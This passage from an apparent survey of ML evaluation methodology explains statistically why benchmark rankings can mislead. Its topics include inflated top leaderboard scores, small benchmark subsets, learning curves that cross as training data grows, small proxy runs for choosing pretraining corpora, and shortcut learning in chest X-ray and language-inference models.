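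When models solve some tasks and fail others, each task yields one right-or-wrong result however long it took, so the ordinary formula applies even to very hard tasks. Some builders of tests for AI agents seem to think that very hard tasks make up for small numbers, since nobody solves them by guessing. Wang accepts this for extreme cases, such as a model solving an important open problem, where one item would be enough to impress anyone.

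### The luck of the top scorer

The calculations so far apply to two models picked in advance. Leaderboard readers usually pick the model with the highest score, and that score tends to be too high, because a model is more likely to finish first when chance errors raise its score.

If 20 models each have a true accuracy of 70% and are tested on 200 items, the standard error of each model's score is √(0.21/200), or 3.2 points. The largest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score will average about 76%, six points too high. On 200 new items, the winner's expected score is 70% again, and it has a one in 20 chance of finishing first. Someone comparing the two sets of scores might wrongly conclude that the winner had failed to generalize.

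Correlated errors reduce the effect. When a sample happens to contain easy questions, every model's score rises, so only luck that differs between models affects which one wins. If the errors of any two models have a correlation r, the expected inflation is multiplied by √(1 - r). Wang's rule that the variance of the difference is about p(1 - p) corresponds to r = 0.5, which reduces the six points to 4.3.

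Real leaderboards also contain many models that are too weak to win by luck, so the inflation depends on the number of strong contenders. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (*SOTA or Luck?*, 2026) estimated this inflation for 14 leaderboards. They repeatedly drew a somewhat smaller random set of tasks from each benchmark, ranked the models again, and recorded how far the winner's score on the drawn tasks exceeded its score on the full set. They then scaled this excess to the size of the full benchmark. Drawing whole tasks preserves the correlation between models' scores. The last column of the table gives the number of models in the leading tier, whose plausible ranks all share at least one position.

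| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Inflation of the top score, in points | Leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 3.86 | 19 |
| Tau2, airline customer service | 50 | 7 | 3.07 | 5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, software | 300 | 14 | 1.50 | 9 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software | 500 | 173 | 0.90 | 13 |
| LiveBench, several areas pooled | 318 | 81 | 0.12 | 1 |
| WildBench, requests from real users | 988 | 63 | 0.09 | 2 |

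Inflation is largest on small benchmarks, but it doesn't depend only on the number of tasks. The pooled LiveBench set has fewer tasks than SWE-bench Verified but much less inflation, because one model has a clear lead.

On SWE-bench Verified, two systems shared first place with 79.2%. Each came first in about 30% of the redrawn benchmarks, while the third-place system came first in 26%. The benchmark's record rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.9 points. The scores alone don't show whether those seven new leaders were better than their predecessors.

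To check the correction, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark in half, picked the winner on one half and scored it on the other. The winner's score was off by 2.4 points on average before the correction and 0.7 after it. The correction accounts only for chance in which tasks a benchmark contains, not for prediction noise, contamination or the habit of submitting many versions and publishing the best. Halving the inflation in the winner's score takes about four times as many tasks.

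### Choosing a small part of a benchmark

Running a model on thousands of questions is expensive, so some developers use a micro-benchmark, a small subset that stands in for the whole. Its designers try to beat the sampling formula by choosing informative items. They start from the answers of source models, which somebody has already run on the full benchmark. Yauney and colleagues compared four ways of using those answers:

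- Anchor Points groups items on which the source models' confidence in the right answer rises and falls together. It tests new models on the most central item of each group and weights the result by the size of the group.
- tinyBenchmarks fits a statistical model from educational testing that describes each item by traits such as difficulty. It then groups similar items and picks one near the centre of each group.
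- Stratified sampling sorts items by the source models' average confidence and draws at random from each level.
- A diversity method spreads its choices as widely as possible over the patterns of source-model answers.

They compared these with plain random sampling on four benchmarks, using several hundred models from public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they checked whether the subset gave the same order as the full benchmark. They summarized the results as the minimum detectable ability difference, the smallest gap on the full benchmark at which a subset orders the pair the same way at least 80% of the time.

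With ten test items, Anchor Points was by far the best method, but it could not reliably order two models less than 3 points apart on MMLU, 3.5 on MMLU-Pro (a harder version with 12,032 questions), 6 on BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of difficult language tasks) or 6.5 on GPQA (448 graduate-level questions). On MMLU, tinyBenchmarks needed a gap of 12.5 points and random selection needed 20.

The advantage of choosing items carefully shrinks quickly as their number grows. These are the minimum detectable differences on MMLU-Pro, in points:

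| Items | Random | tinyBenchmarks | Anchor Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.6 | 5.2 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

The paired-difference formula predicts the values in the random-items column well. With d = 0.20 and ties counted as failures, it gives 6.3 points for 50 items and 4.2 points for 100.

At around 250 items, random sampling was competitive with the other methods, and every method could detect differences of 2 points or less. Anchor Points was the worst method at 1,000 items. Yauney and colleagues suspect that its groups become too uneven. On MMLU-Pro, 47% of the 1,000 chosen items represented only themselves, while the largest tenth of the groups contained half of the benchmark. Adding more source models helped less than adding a few more items. A developer who wants to order similar models therefore needs a few hundred items with any of these methods, and can draw them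 at random.

People usually compare models of about the same size, which tend to have similar scores. Yauney and colleagues tested 32 models with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), all trained to follow instructions. Most scored between 27% and 40% on MMLU-Pro, and 51% of the pairs were at most 5 points apart. No method could reliably order such pairs with 25 items. It may still order a pair correctly nearly 80% of the time if the gap is just under 5 points, but only about half the time if the scores are nearly equal. With 1,000 items, most methods could detect a gap of 2 points, which still left 21% of the pairs too close to order reliably.

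These figures measure agreement with the full benchmark, which is itself a sample. Yauney and colleagues therefore also chose items from one half of each benchmark and checked the models' order on the other half. The detectable difference rose by at most half a point when they drew subsets from a whole benchmark, and by about one point for most methods when they chose a separate subset for each subject.

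### Neighbours and complete orders

Ordering most pairs of models correctly takes far fewer test items than getting the whole ranking right. Smock, Sokolov and colleagues (2025), in *PubTables-v2*, measured the difference on a benchmark for extracting tables from the pages of scientific articles. They drew 1,000 random subsets at each of several sizes and compared the models' order on each subset with their order on the full page-level test set of 7,680 pages.

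| Pages in the subset | All pairs in the same order | Neighbouring pairs in the same order | Whole ranking unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 90% | 67% | under 1% |
| 4,000 | – | 90% | 33% |

With 500 pages, about 76% of neighbouring pairs kept their order. The 90% for all pairs at 63 pages is high because it includes many easy comparisons. The weakest model scored 0.22 out of 1 on this task and the best scored 0.96, so almost any handful of pages will separate them. But Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.9106 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.9102. A single near-tie like this means the chance of getting the complete order right is at most about 50%, though choosing the wrong one of these two models would make little difference.

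The subsets of 4,000 pages also indicate how far to trust the full test set. Scores on about half the pages, drawn without repeats, differ from the full set's scores by about as much as the full set's scores differ from those on an unlimited number of pages. So even with 7,680 pages, the chance that the published order is entirely correct is probably only about one in three.

Rankings were more stable on a knowledge test with far fewer items. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ranked 42 models on 899 multiple-choice questions from 261 disciplines, averaging scores over four attempts per question. When half of the questions were drawn at random, the order of the top ten models agreed with their order on the full test at a Kendall's tau of 0.89, which means that two or three of the 45 pairs changed places. The leader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, stayed first in 94% of the draws.

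The ranking is stable largely because some of the models' scores are far apart. Gemini led by 3.25 points, and the fourth-place model was 3.6 points behind the third. Lower in the top ten, most neighbours were about a point apart, and Jin and colleagues warn against reading anything into gaps of less than about 2 points. Even that threshold seems too low. If a lead of 3.25 points disappears in 6% of half-size draws, the margin of error on the full test is more likely to be 3 or 4 points. Jin and colleagues describe their stability figures as preliminary.

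### Why HELM's ranking survived a tenfold cut

The best evidence that benchmarks have more items than they need comes from HELM, a broad collection of language-model tests. The full version has about 65,000 items in 16 groups called scenarios, and evaluating one model can cost more than $10,000. In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) recalculated the ranks of 37 models using fewer and fewer items per scenario. With a tenth of the items, the ranks were nearly the same as on the full benchmark. With one 400th, about 160 items in total, the models still fell into the same small groups.

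This is consistent with Yauney and colleagues' micro-benchmark study, because the subsets that failed there had between 10 and 100 items, while a tenth of HELM is still 6,500. By the paired formula, 6,500 items are enough to correctly order two models whose scores differ by two points more than 99.9% of the time. The formula is only a rough guide here, because HELM ranks models by how often they beat one another across scenarios and not by overall accuracy.

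The two studies also measured different things. Perlitz and colleagues found that neighbours in HELM's ranking often swapped places when they redrew the items, even with the full number of items. Models two places apart swapped less than 5% of the time with a quarter of the computation, and for models much further apart a hundredth was enough. The rough order survived the cut in computation, and a chart of ranks or a rank correlation mostly reflects that rough order. Thirty-seven models form 666 pairs, of which only 36 are neighbours. If 36 of the 37 models each traded places with a neighbour, 18 pairs would change order and tau would still be 0.95.

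Yauney and colleagues give a similar explanation for why top models seem to hold their ranks on small subsets. Among their 32 models of equal size, 25 items were enough to distinguish the best model from two-thirds of the others, but a mid-ranked model from only a third. A strong model will therefore usually stay near the top, even though 25 items are too few to distinguish it from its closest rivals.

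Cutting items from HELM harmed its ranking less than cutting scenarios did. Perlitz and colleagues found that a different choice of scenarios could easily have changed the ranking and the winner, and adding items to the same scenarios would not remove this error. HELM ran each item three times, with a different set of worked examples in the prompt each time. For the same number of runs, the researchers got more reliable results by drawing a new item and a random set of examples for each run.

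Perlitz and colleagues used these findings to design Flash-HELM, a procedure that saves computation by testing weak models on fewer items. It first tests a new model on 20 items from each scenario, or 320 in all. If the result, with a margin for error, places the model in the bottom tier (rank 20 or lower), testing stops. Otherwise it continues with 50, 200 and 1,000 items per scenario, since models nearer the top are ranked more precisely, and only a contender for first place gets the full set. On seven new models, Flash-HELM gave ranks close to the full benchmark's and cut computation by up to 200 times. It can't determine which model is best, because the full benchmark can't either; Perlitz and colleagues write that "discussing the top model is pointless" with HELM as it stood.

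## Whether the order survives more training data

The learning method that does better on a small training sample may do worse on a larger one, because adding training data produces different models, whereas adding test items measures finished models more accurately. Developers run this risk whenever they compare methods on a small sample and use the winner for a large training run.

### Learning curves and why they cross

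A learning curve plots a method's error against the number of training examples, n. In *The Shape of Learning Curves*, Viering and Loog (2021) define this error as the average over many training sets of size n, which is the quantity R(P, D, n) from the comparison of learning methods. They advise retuning a method's settings at each size, because the best settings can depend strongly on n.

Two curves can cross when one method has stronger built-in assumptions than the other. Logistic regression adds up weighted input variables, so it can only separate two classes with a straight line or a flat surface. A modest number of examples is enough to estimate the weights, but if the true boundary is curved, more data will not make a straight line fit it. A decision tree splits the examples repeatedly with questions such as "is the income above 30,000?", and it can approximate a boundary of any shape.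 With few examples, however, it fits accidents of the sample as well as real patterns. More data reduces the error from sensitivity to the particular sample, which statisticians call variance, but not the error from wrong assumptions, which they call bias.

Suppose the errors of two methods follow these power laws:

error of A = 0.5 × n^-0.2

error of B = 2 × n^-0.35

| Training examples | Error of A | Error of B |
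|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.126 | 0.178 |
| 10,300 | 0.079 | 0.079 |
| 100,000 | 0.050 | 0.036 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.032 | 0.016 |

Setting the two errors equal gives n^0.15 = 4, so the curves cross at n = 4^(1/0.15), or about 10,300 examples. A developer who tests both methods on 1,000 examples will choose A, but with a million examples A will make twice as many errors as B.

The developer could try to predict the crossing by measuring both methods at several small sizes and extending the curves. This is difficult because the crossing point is very sensitive to the exponents. If B's exponent were -0.40 instead of -0.35, the curves would cross at about 1,000 examples, and if it were -0.30, at about a million.

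When two models' errors fall with more training data as power laws with the same exponent, their order never changes, because one error is always the same multiple of the other. Viering and Loog describe a 2017 study by Hestness and colleagues that found something close to this for neural networks in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. The exponent depended mostly on the domain, while the architecture mostly changed the multiplier. If this held exactly, networks trained on the same kind of data would keep their order. But Viering and Loog object that the study didn't compare the power law with other formulas or analyse how well it fitted. The pattern also appeared only after the researchers had tuned the settings and the model size for each amount of data.

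### Early evidence of crossings

Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, studied the task of choosing between words that people confuse, such as "then" and "than". Any well-edited text shows the right answer, so they could collect a billion words of training text without labeling it by hand. This was a thousand times more than anyone had used for the task. They trained four methods on growing portions of the text and tested them on a million words from the *Wall Street Journal*.

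The simplest method was a memory-based learner, which picks the confusable word that appeared most often between the same two neighbouring words. Banko and Brill report in a companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, that this learner was among the best with a million words and the worst with a billion. This is probably because the other methods could also use parts of speech and words further away, whereas more text can't help the memory-based learner when the clue is five words away.

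Combining three of the methods by voting beat the best single method on very small corpora, but it added little beyond a million words and reduced accuracy on the largest corpora. The experiments covered only ten sets of words, and the companion paper used every method without tuning, so the exact corpus sizes at which the rankings changed mean little.

Viering and Loog cite *Tree Induction vs. Logistic Regression* (Perlich, Provost and Simonoff, 2003) as the most convincing evidence that learning curves cross. Perlich and colleagues drew curves for decision trees and logistic regression on 36 two-class datasets, averaging ten runs per dataset. The largest training set for each dataset had between 320 and 1.2 million examples. The curves crossed on 15 datasets. One method led throughout on 14, and the other seven gave ties or mixed results.

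Logistic regression was generally better on small training sets and trees on large ones. On the largest dataset, which concerned patents, the trees overtook logistic regression only after 100,000 examples. Perlich and colleagues calculated how much a biased choice of training-set sizes could change the overall result. With sizes that favoured trees, the trees won on 22 datasets, tied on 13 and lost on one. With sizes that favoured logistic regression, the trees won on 8, tied on 14 and lost on 14.

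This helps explain why an earlier comparison of 33 algorithms ranked logistic regression second and C4.5, a popular tree method, seventeenth. Its training sets averaged 900 examples, while the median for Perlich and colleagues was 12,800. They also improved C4.5 by averaging many trees, so training set size may not account for the whole difference in results.

The amount of noise also mattered. Trees were more accurate on 19 of the 21 datasets whose classes could be separated fairly cleanly. On the ten noisier datasets where the methods differed, logistic regression won six, tied two and lost two. More data therefore doesn't guarantee that trees, the more flexible method, will become more accurate than logistic regression, at least at the dataset sizes available in practice.

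### The hypothesis that large networks keep their order

Logistic regression and trees differ greatly in flexibility. Large neural networks can all represent almost any boundary, so the usual reason for a crossing may not apply to them. Bornschein, Visin and Osindero (2020), in *Small Data, Big Decisions*, proposed that such networks keep their order at every training size. Their hypothesis has four conditions:

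- Both networks are sufficiently large, which in their experiments meant that doubling the number of parameters brought no noticeable improvement.
- Both have a well-tuned optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training.
- All the training sets come from the same source.
- Both networks stay well beyond the interpolation threshold, the size at which a network can only just fit all its training examples.

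If network A has a lower expected error than network B at one training size under these conditions, it should have a lower expected error at all other sizes.

Bornschein and colleagues tested whether networks keep their ranking as training data grows, using CIFAR-10, ImageNet and two collections of handwritten characters. Their training sets ranged from a few examples per class to the full dataset, and they chose the learning rate separately for each architecture and size. To make a change in ranking more likely, they included some mediocre designs and S3TA, a network that looks at different parts of an image in turn. They repeated training with 30 random seeds on the smaller datasets and five on ImageNet, and no two networks' performance curves crossed outside their uncertainty bands. They excluded logistic regression from the hypothesis because enlarging it can't make it flexible enough.

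They also argue that small training sets can be better for choosing a network. With almost no data, every network performs at chance, and with unlimited data, all good networks approach the lowest possible error, so the differences in error between networks are largest somewhere in between. On ImageNet, about a tenth of the images was enough to compare networks clearly, and ResNets (a widely used family of convolutional networks) finished training in a quarter to a seventh of the usual steps.

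The evidence does not fully establish the hypothesis. Two networks with similar performance could change order within the uncertainty bands without anyone noticing, and developers find such pairs the hardest to choose between. Bornschein and colleagues know of no theoretical argument for the hypothesis. Viering and Loog accept that deep learning may be different but suspect that there are exceptions nobody yet understands.

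### The Vision Transformer

A possible exception appeared in the same year. A convolutional network is built on the assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in the picture. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Vision Transformer, or ViT, which relies much less on these assumptions. It cuts the picture into small squares, treats them like the words of a sentence, and has to learn from the data how they relate to one another.

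Dosovitskiy and colleagues pretrained ResNets and vision transformers (ViTs) on three datasets, then fine-tuned them on ImageNet. The ResNets were better after pretraining on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, but the ViTs overtook them with larger datasets. After pretraining on JFT-300M, Google's in-house collection of 303 million images, a large ViT scored 87.8% on ImageNet, compared with 87.5% for the best ResNet. The ViT also needed less than a tenth of the computing time.

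These three datasets differ in number of classes (1,000, 21,000 and 18,000) as well as size, and the number of classes can change the order of architectures by itself. A second experiment avoids this problem by using random subsets of JFT with 9, 30 and 90 million images, along with the full set. ViT-B/32, which takes slightly less computation than ResNet50, did much worse than ResNet50 on 9 million images but better on 90 million or more. A larger pair, ViT-L/16 and a ResNet with 152 layers, also changed order.

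This does not refute the ranking hypothesis, because neither experiment meets all its conditions. The comparison of three datasets used data from different sources, although the researchers tuned the regularization (settings that discourage memorizing) for the smaller datasets. The JFT subsets came from one source, but Dosovitskiy and colleagues used the same settings for every size and no extra regularization, because they wanted to study the architectures and not the effect of regularization.

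The networks were also not "sufficiently large" in the sense of the hypothesis. On JFT, bigger ViTs kept doing better, with no sign of a limit, but with ImageNet pretraining the large ViT did worse than the medium one. Bornschein and colleagues found that giving a ResNet 16 times the usual number of parameters did not hurt its performance, even with two or three images per class. Either transformers behave differently or these ViTs had the wrong settings for so little data.

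The hypothesis survives if read strictly, but its conditions limit its use. Developers who train on hundreds of millions of images usually can't afford a network so large that doubling its size would bring no improvement. A language model trained on a hundred tokens per parameter is probably far too small to fit all its training text. The hypothesis doesn't cover how methods rank in such cases, which include most of the expensive training runs whose results developers would like to predict from small ones.

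The crossing point also depends on how people train the networks. Dosovitskiy and colleagues noted that strong regularization was key when they trained ViTs on ImageNet alone. Yet ViT-B/16 beat ResNet 152 when Salaudeen and Hardt trained both from scratch on ImageNot's million images. For that pair, the crossing must have moved below about a million images. The architecture hadn't changed, so better training settings are the likely reason, though a newer recipe might have helped the ResNet too. The claim that transformers need more data than convolutional networks therefore depends on training recipes as well as architectures, and it can go out of date as recipes change.

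### Choosing methods on small samples of tabular data

Much of the data in business and medicine is tabular. On this kind of data, older methods still compete with neural networks, and training sets are often small. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) records learning curves for 28 methods on 265 tabular datasets. Its main analysis uses 72 carefully selected datasets and 25 repeats of each curve.

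About 14% of the curves were ill-behaved, meaning that the error rose at some point as data were added, or that the gains didn't diminish steadily. Up to 5% could be false alarms by the study's standard. The ill-behaved share was 1.5% for decision trees and 38% for linear discriminant analysis, a classical method that draws straight boundaries. Its error peaks when there are about as many training examples as input variables, so a comparison at that size would make it look much worse than a comparison with fewer or more examples.

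Yan and colleagues then tested how crossings affect successive halving, a common way to save computation. The procedure trains all the candidates on a small sample, drops the worst, trains the rest on a larger sample, and repeats until one is left. They ran it on two groups of five methods. In the group whose curves rarely cross, it almost always picked the best method or the runner-up. In the group whose curves often cross, it picked the best method less often, and the chosen method's error was further above the lowest in the group.

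This doesn't fully isolate the effect of crossings, because methods far apart in quality rarely cross and are also easier to tell apart in a noisy comparison. The first group may have been easier for both reasons.

All the methods ran with default settings, and tuning might remove some of the odd shapes in the curves. For simple neural networks, rescaling each input variable to a standard spread removed most of these shapes, and some of the peaks arose because the batch size (the number of examples per training step) interacted with the size of the training set. This is consistent with the ranking hypothesis, which covers only well-tuned networks. Yan and colleagues also cite earlier findings that extending the curves with fitted formulas often works no better than simply choosing whichever method is ahead at the largest size tested.

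### Small training runs for language models

Developers of language models face a related problem when they choose training text, because they can't afford to train a full-sized model on every candidate corpus. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes the standard approach as training small "proxy" models on each corpus and ranking the corpora by the results. This compares data recipes (choices of sources, filters and mixtures) and keeps the learning method the same. The model usually grows along with the amount of text, so if two recipes switch places at a larger scale, either the larger model or the additional text can be the cause.

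In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 corpora, using 100 tokens per parameter. They ranked the corpora at each size by the models' average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, then compared the ranking at each smaller size with the ranking at 1 billion parameters.

The ranking at 150 million parameters put about 80% of the pairs in the right order and took roughly 2% of the computation of the large runs. About 60 of the 300 pairs were reversed, which corresponds to a Kendall's tau of about 0.6. Eight methods that fitted curves to results from several small sizes and extrapolated did no better for the same computation.

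Some of the pairs must have reversed by chance. For some corpora, scores from repeated runs at 1 billion parameters had a standard deviation of up to 2 points on most tasks, and even the average of three such runs is uncertain by more than a point. Two corpora whose true scores differ by less than that could easily swap places even if scale had no effect.

The choice of benchmark also made a large difference. ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, gave useful rankings with a hundred-thousandth of the computation that harder cases needed, while BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, gave almost none before the full-sized runs. Small models often score close to chance, so their accuracy contains little information. Magnusson and colleagues got better predictions by recording the probability that a small model gave to the correct answer, even when it preferred a wrong one. On five benchmarks,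 including two for programming, this method ordered more than 80% of the pairs correctly with 0.01% of the target computation.

*Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) states that tiny proxy runs tend to become inaccurate for mathematics and code because the models have had too little training. The result above shows that a better scoring rule can recover some of the missing signal, at least when the target model has 1 billion parameters.

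A high share of correct pairs doesn't guarantee a good choice. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) re-examined the DataDecide results and calculated that a ranking with 92% of the pairs in the right order could still put the worst corpus first, even though it scored 7.6 points below the best. No small size in DataDecide got more than 89% of the pairs right, so the percentage alone can't rule that out. But this is a worst case, and in the actual data, sizes with more correct pairs also tended to lead to better choices of corpus (tau = 0.82).

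### Settings, repetition and filters

DataDecide used the same training settings for every corpus at a given model size. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that this apparently fair rule can produce the wrong order, because developers tune the final model's settings to its data. They trained 125-million-parameter models on DCLM, a popular web corpus, and on a version of it with stricter removal of duplicates. DCLM did better at one common learning rate, but the stricter version did better at a slightly higher one. The order reversed on both the loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) and average accuracy over five benchmarks.

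They explain this with a single training step. If η is the learning rate, the step changes the loss on new text by approximately

change in loss = -aη + cη²

Here a measures how well the direction of the step suits the new text, and c reflects how the loss curves along that direction, which matters more for longer steps. Suppose corpus 1 has a = 3 and c = 2, and corpus 2 has a = 2 and c = 0.5. With a step size of η = 0.1, the loss falls by 0.28 for corpus 1 and 0.195 for corpus 2. With η = 1, it falls by 1 for corpus 1 and 1.5 for corpus 2, so the order reverses.

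Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training the proxies at a very low learning rate, where the term with a determines the order. They ranked 23 data recipes on the 125-million-parameter model and on a 1-billion-parameter model that they tuned separately for each recipe. At a standard learning rate, many recipes ranked differently on the two models. At a rate at least 30 times lower, Spearman's rho between the two rankings rose above 0.95. Their mathematical proof covers only a simplified kind of network, and the comparison ranks recipes by loss. The comparison still suggests that poor settings cause some apparent effects of scale, as may be true of the Vision Transformer.

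Better settings may not prevent every reversal. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) examines how many times to repeat a limited supply of text. On text derived from Wikipedia, 36 repetitions gave a lower loss than 24 in a model with 35 million parameters. At 80 million parameters, 24 repetitions gave the lower loss, by 0.139 nats. Larger models can memorize more, which may be why they tolerate less repetition. More runs of the small model would measure the first result more precisely, but they wouldn't show how the gap changes as the model grows.

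Filters may have the same problem. Developers commonly remove low-quality web pages before training. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) studied training with plenty of computation and little data, and its experiments suggest that not filtering works best when there is enough computation. A filter raises the average quality of the pages but leaves fewer of them, and this loss should matter more when there is enough computation to train on every page several times. A filter that performs best in small, short runs could therefore perform worse than the alternatives in the final one.

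The evidence on filters is mixed. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) trained models of several sizes on different shares of the highest-rated pages. After allowing for noise, it found no clear trend in the best share as computation grew, and it attributes another group's finding that there is one to extrapolation. The two results may be compatible, because a trend that depends on running out of text needn't appear while text is plentiful.

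### Experiments that could decide the question

The ranking hypothesis covers every training size, so one crossing in a well-run experiment would refute it. A good test would train convolutional networks and vision transformers on random subsets of one large collection, from a million images to several hundred million. At each subset size, the experimenters would give every architecture the same amount of tuning, including its regularization, and enlarge it until doubling its size no longer helped. They would also need several runs per subset size to measure the noise. A crossing would count if one network led on small subsets and trailed on large ones, both by clearly more than the noise. If the crossing that Dosovitskiy and colleagues found disappeared under these conditions, tuning or network size must have caused it.

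Most developers have a fixed computing budget, so the experimenters should repeat the test with equal computation for each network. The curves might cross in that test even if the hypothesis is true, and its result would be more useful to someone choosing an architecture.

The evidence on data recipes is weakest for large models. The target models in DataDecide and in the main comparison by Wang and colleagues had 1 billion parameters, far fewer than the models that companies sell. Repeating the comparison of all 25 corpora at ten times that size would take about 100 times the computation if the amount of text grew in proportion. A smaller experiment would use only the pairs of corpora whose gap narrowed steadily between the small runs and 1 billion parameters, since those are the most likely to swap places, and a few pairs whose gap stayed constant for comparison. With separate tuning and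 repeated runs for each corpus, it would show whether a narrowing gap predicts a reversal and how many points a developer loses by trusting the small runs.

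## Shortcut learning and the models it favours

Adding test items or training data doesn't correct a ranking if the new data contain the same misleading cue as the old. Most photographs of cows also show grass, for example, so a model can do well on cows by recognizing grass. A cue like this, which predicts the right answer in a benchmark but not in general, is called a shortcut.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrate the problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* with a small network they trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing when the arrangement changed. It had learned the positions of the objects, although a person would have used their shapes. Counting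 white pixels would also have told them apart, because the moons were smaller.

A test set from the same source can't distinguish these three rules, because the cue always matches the label in it. Held-out items can expose memorization but not shortcut learning. Geirhos and colleagues add that shortcuts rarely disappear when a dataset grows by orders of magnitude.

### When a shortcut reverses the order

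Suppose a cue agrees with the label in 95% of a benchmark's items but in only 60% of broader data. A model that always follows the cue will score 95% on the benchmark and 60% on the broader data. Another model ignores the cue, uses the content, and is right 90% of the time on both. It will rank below the first model on the benchmark but above it on the broader data.

| Model | Cue agrees with label | Cue conflicts with label | Benchmark | Broader data |
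|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the cue | 100 | 0 | 95 | 60 |
| Uses the content | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

If a is the share of items where the cue agrees with the label,

accuracy = a × (accuracy where the cue agrees) + (1 - a) × (accuracy where it conflicts)

The cue-follower ranks first whenever a is above 90%. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, its 5-point lead on 1,000 benchmark items has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the benchmark would clearly rank the wrong model first.

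Real models usually use both shortcut cues and content, and in that case a shortcut reverses the order of two models on broader data only if the higher-ranked model relies on it more. If both rely on it equally, both scores fall and the order stays the same. If the higher-ranked model relies on it less, its lead grows. Evidence that models use a shortcut is therefore not enough to show that a benchmark ranks them wrongly.

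### Chest X-rays from several hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested how well convolutional networks worked at outside hospitals on a simulated screening task. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions. According to Geirhos and colleagues, performance was surprisingly low on scans from new hospitals. The network had learned to identify the hospital almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, identifying the hospital was enough for a reasonably good prediction.

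Suppose half of the X-rays in a dataset come from a hospital where 20% of patients have pneumonia and half from one where 1% do. Programs that detect pneumonia are often compared by AUC, the chance that a program rates a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, counting ties as half. A program that recognizes only the hospital would have an AUC of 0.75 on the pooled X-rays but 0.5 at any single hospital, the same as guessing. A network that recognized the disease itself with an AUC of 0.72 would rank below this program on the pooled data and far above it at a new hospital.

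The real case described by Geirhos and colleagues concerns the score of a single classifier, and they don't say whether rival designs changed rank. A lower score on new data also doesn't prove that a model used a shortcut. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a model that detects COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.76 on the original dataset and 0.67 on a second one from the same institution, which overlapped with the first in time but ran almost a year longer. The drop could be due to a misleading cue or to changes in the patients or the disease.

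### Word overlap in language inference

Natural language inference is the task of determining whether one sentence implies another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not. A model that predicts implication whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second will get the first pair right and the second pair wrong.

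*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) reports 2,158 sentence pairs in the training data of MNLI, a large benchmark for this task, where this word-overlap rule gives the right answer and 261 where it doesn't. The rule is right about 89% of the time when it applies. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020) suggests this may be because the online workers who wrote the second sentence of each pair saved effort by reusing words from the first.

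McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a test of 30,000 sentence pairs generated from 30 templates. It targets the word-overlap rule and two narrower versions of it. Each rule gives the wrong answer on half of the pairs that target it. They trained four models on MNLI and tested them on both MNLI and HANS. The table shows accuracy in percent, with HANS scores averaged over the three rules.

| Model | How it reads a sentence | MNLI | HANS, rule right | HANS, rule wrong |
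|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Transformer pretrained on a large body of text | 84 | 97 | 12 |
| ESIM | Words in sequence | 77 | 99 | 1 |
| DA | Words without their order | 72 | 99 | 2 |
| SPINN | Grammatical tree | 67 | 95 | 6 |

Guessing would score 50% in either HANS column, so all four models behaved much as if they were following the rules. The test can be solved, since three linguists averaged 97% on a sample of it.

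BERT ranked first both on MNLI and on the HANS sentence pairs where the shortcut rules fail, so it relied on those rules least. The order of the other three models changed. SPINN rose from last place to second, possibly because its input includes the grammatical structure. Three of the six pairs of models switched places, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0. But one of those three was ESIM and DA, which scored less than a point apart on these sentence pairs, and no model was good enough to use on them. HANS is therefore strong evidence that MNLI scores were misleading, but weaker evidence that the ranking was misleading.

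McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, about 8% of MNLI's size. BERT, ESIM and SPINN now did very well on HANS. DA, which doesn't represent word order, still got only 26% right on the word-overlap pairs where the rule fails. BERT's MNLI score rose slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%, but DA's fell from 72.4% to 66.0% because the added pairs discouraged the shortcut it mostly relied on.

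### Models that are equal on the benchmark and different outside it

Models with similar benchmark scores can also differ greatly on other data. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, varying only the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's development set. On HANS pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

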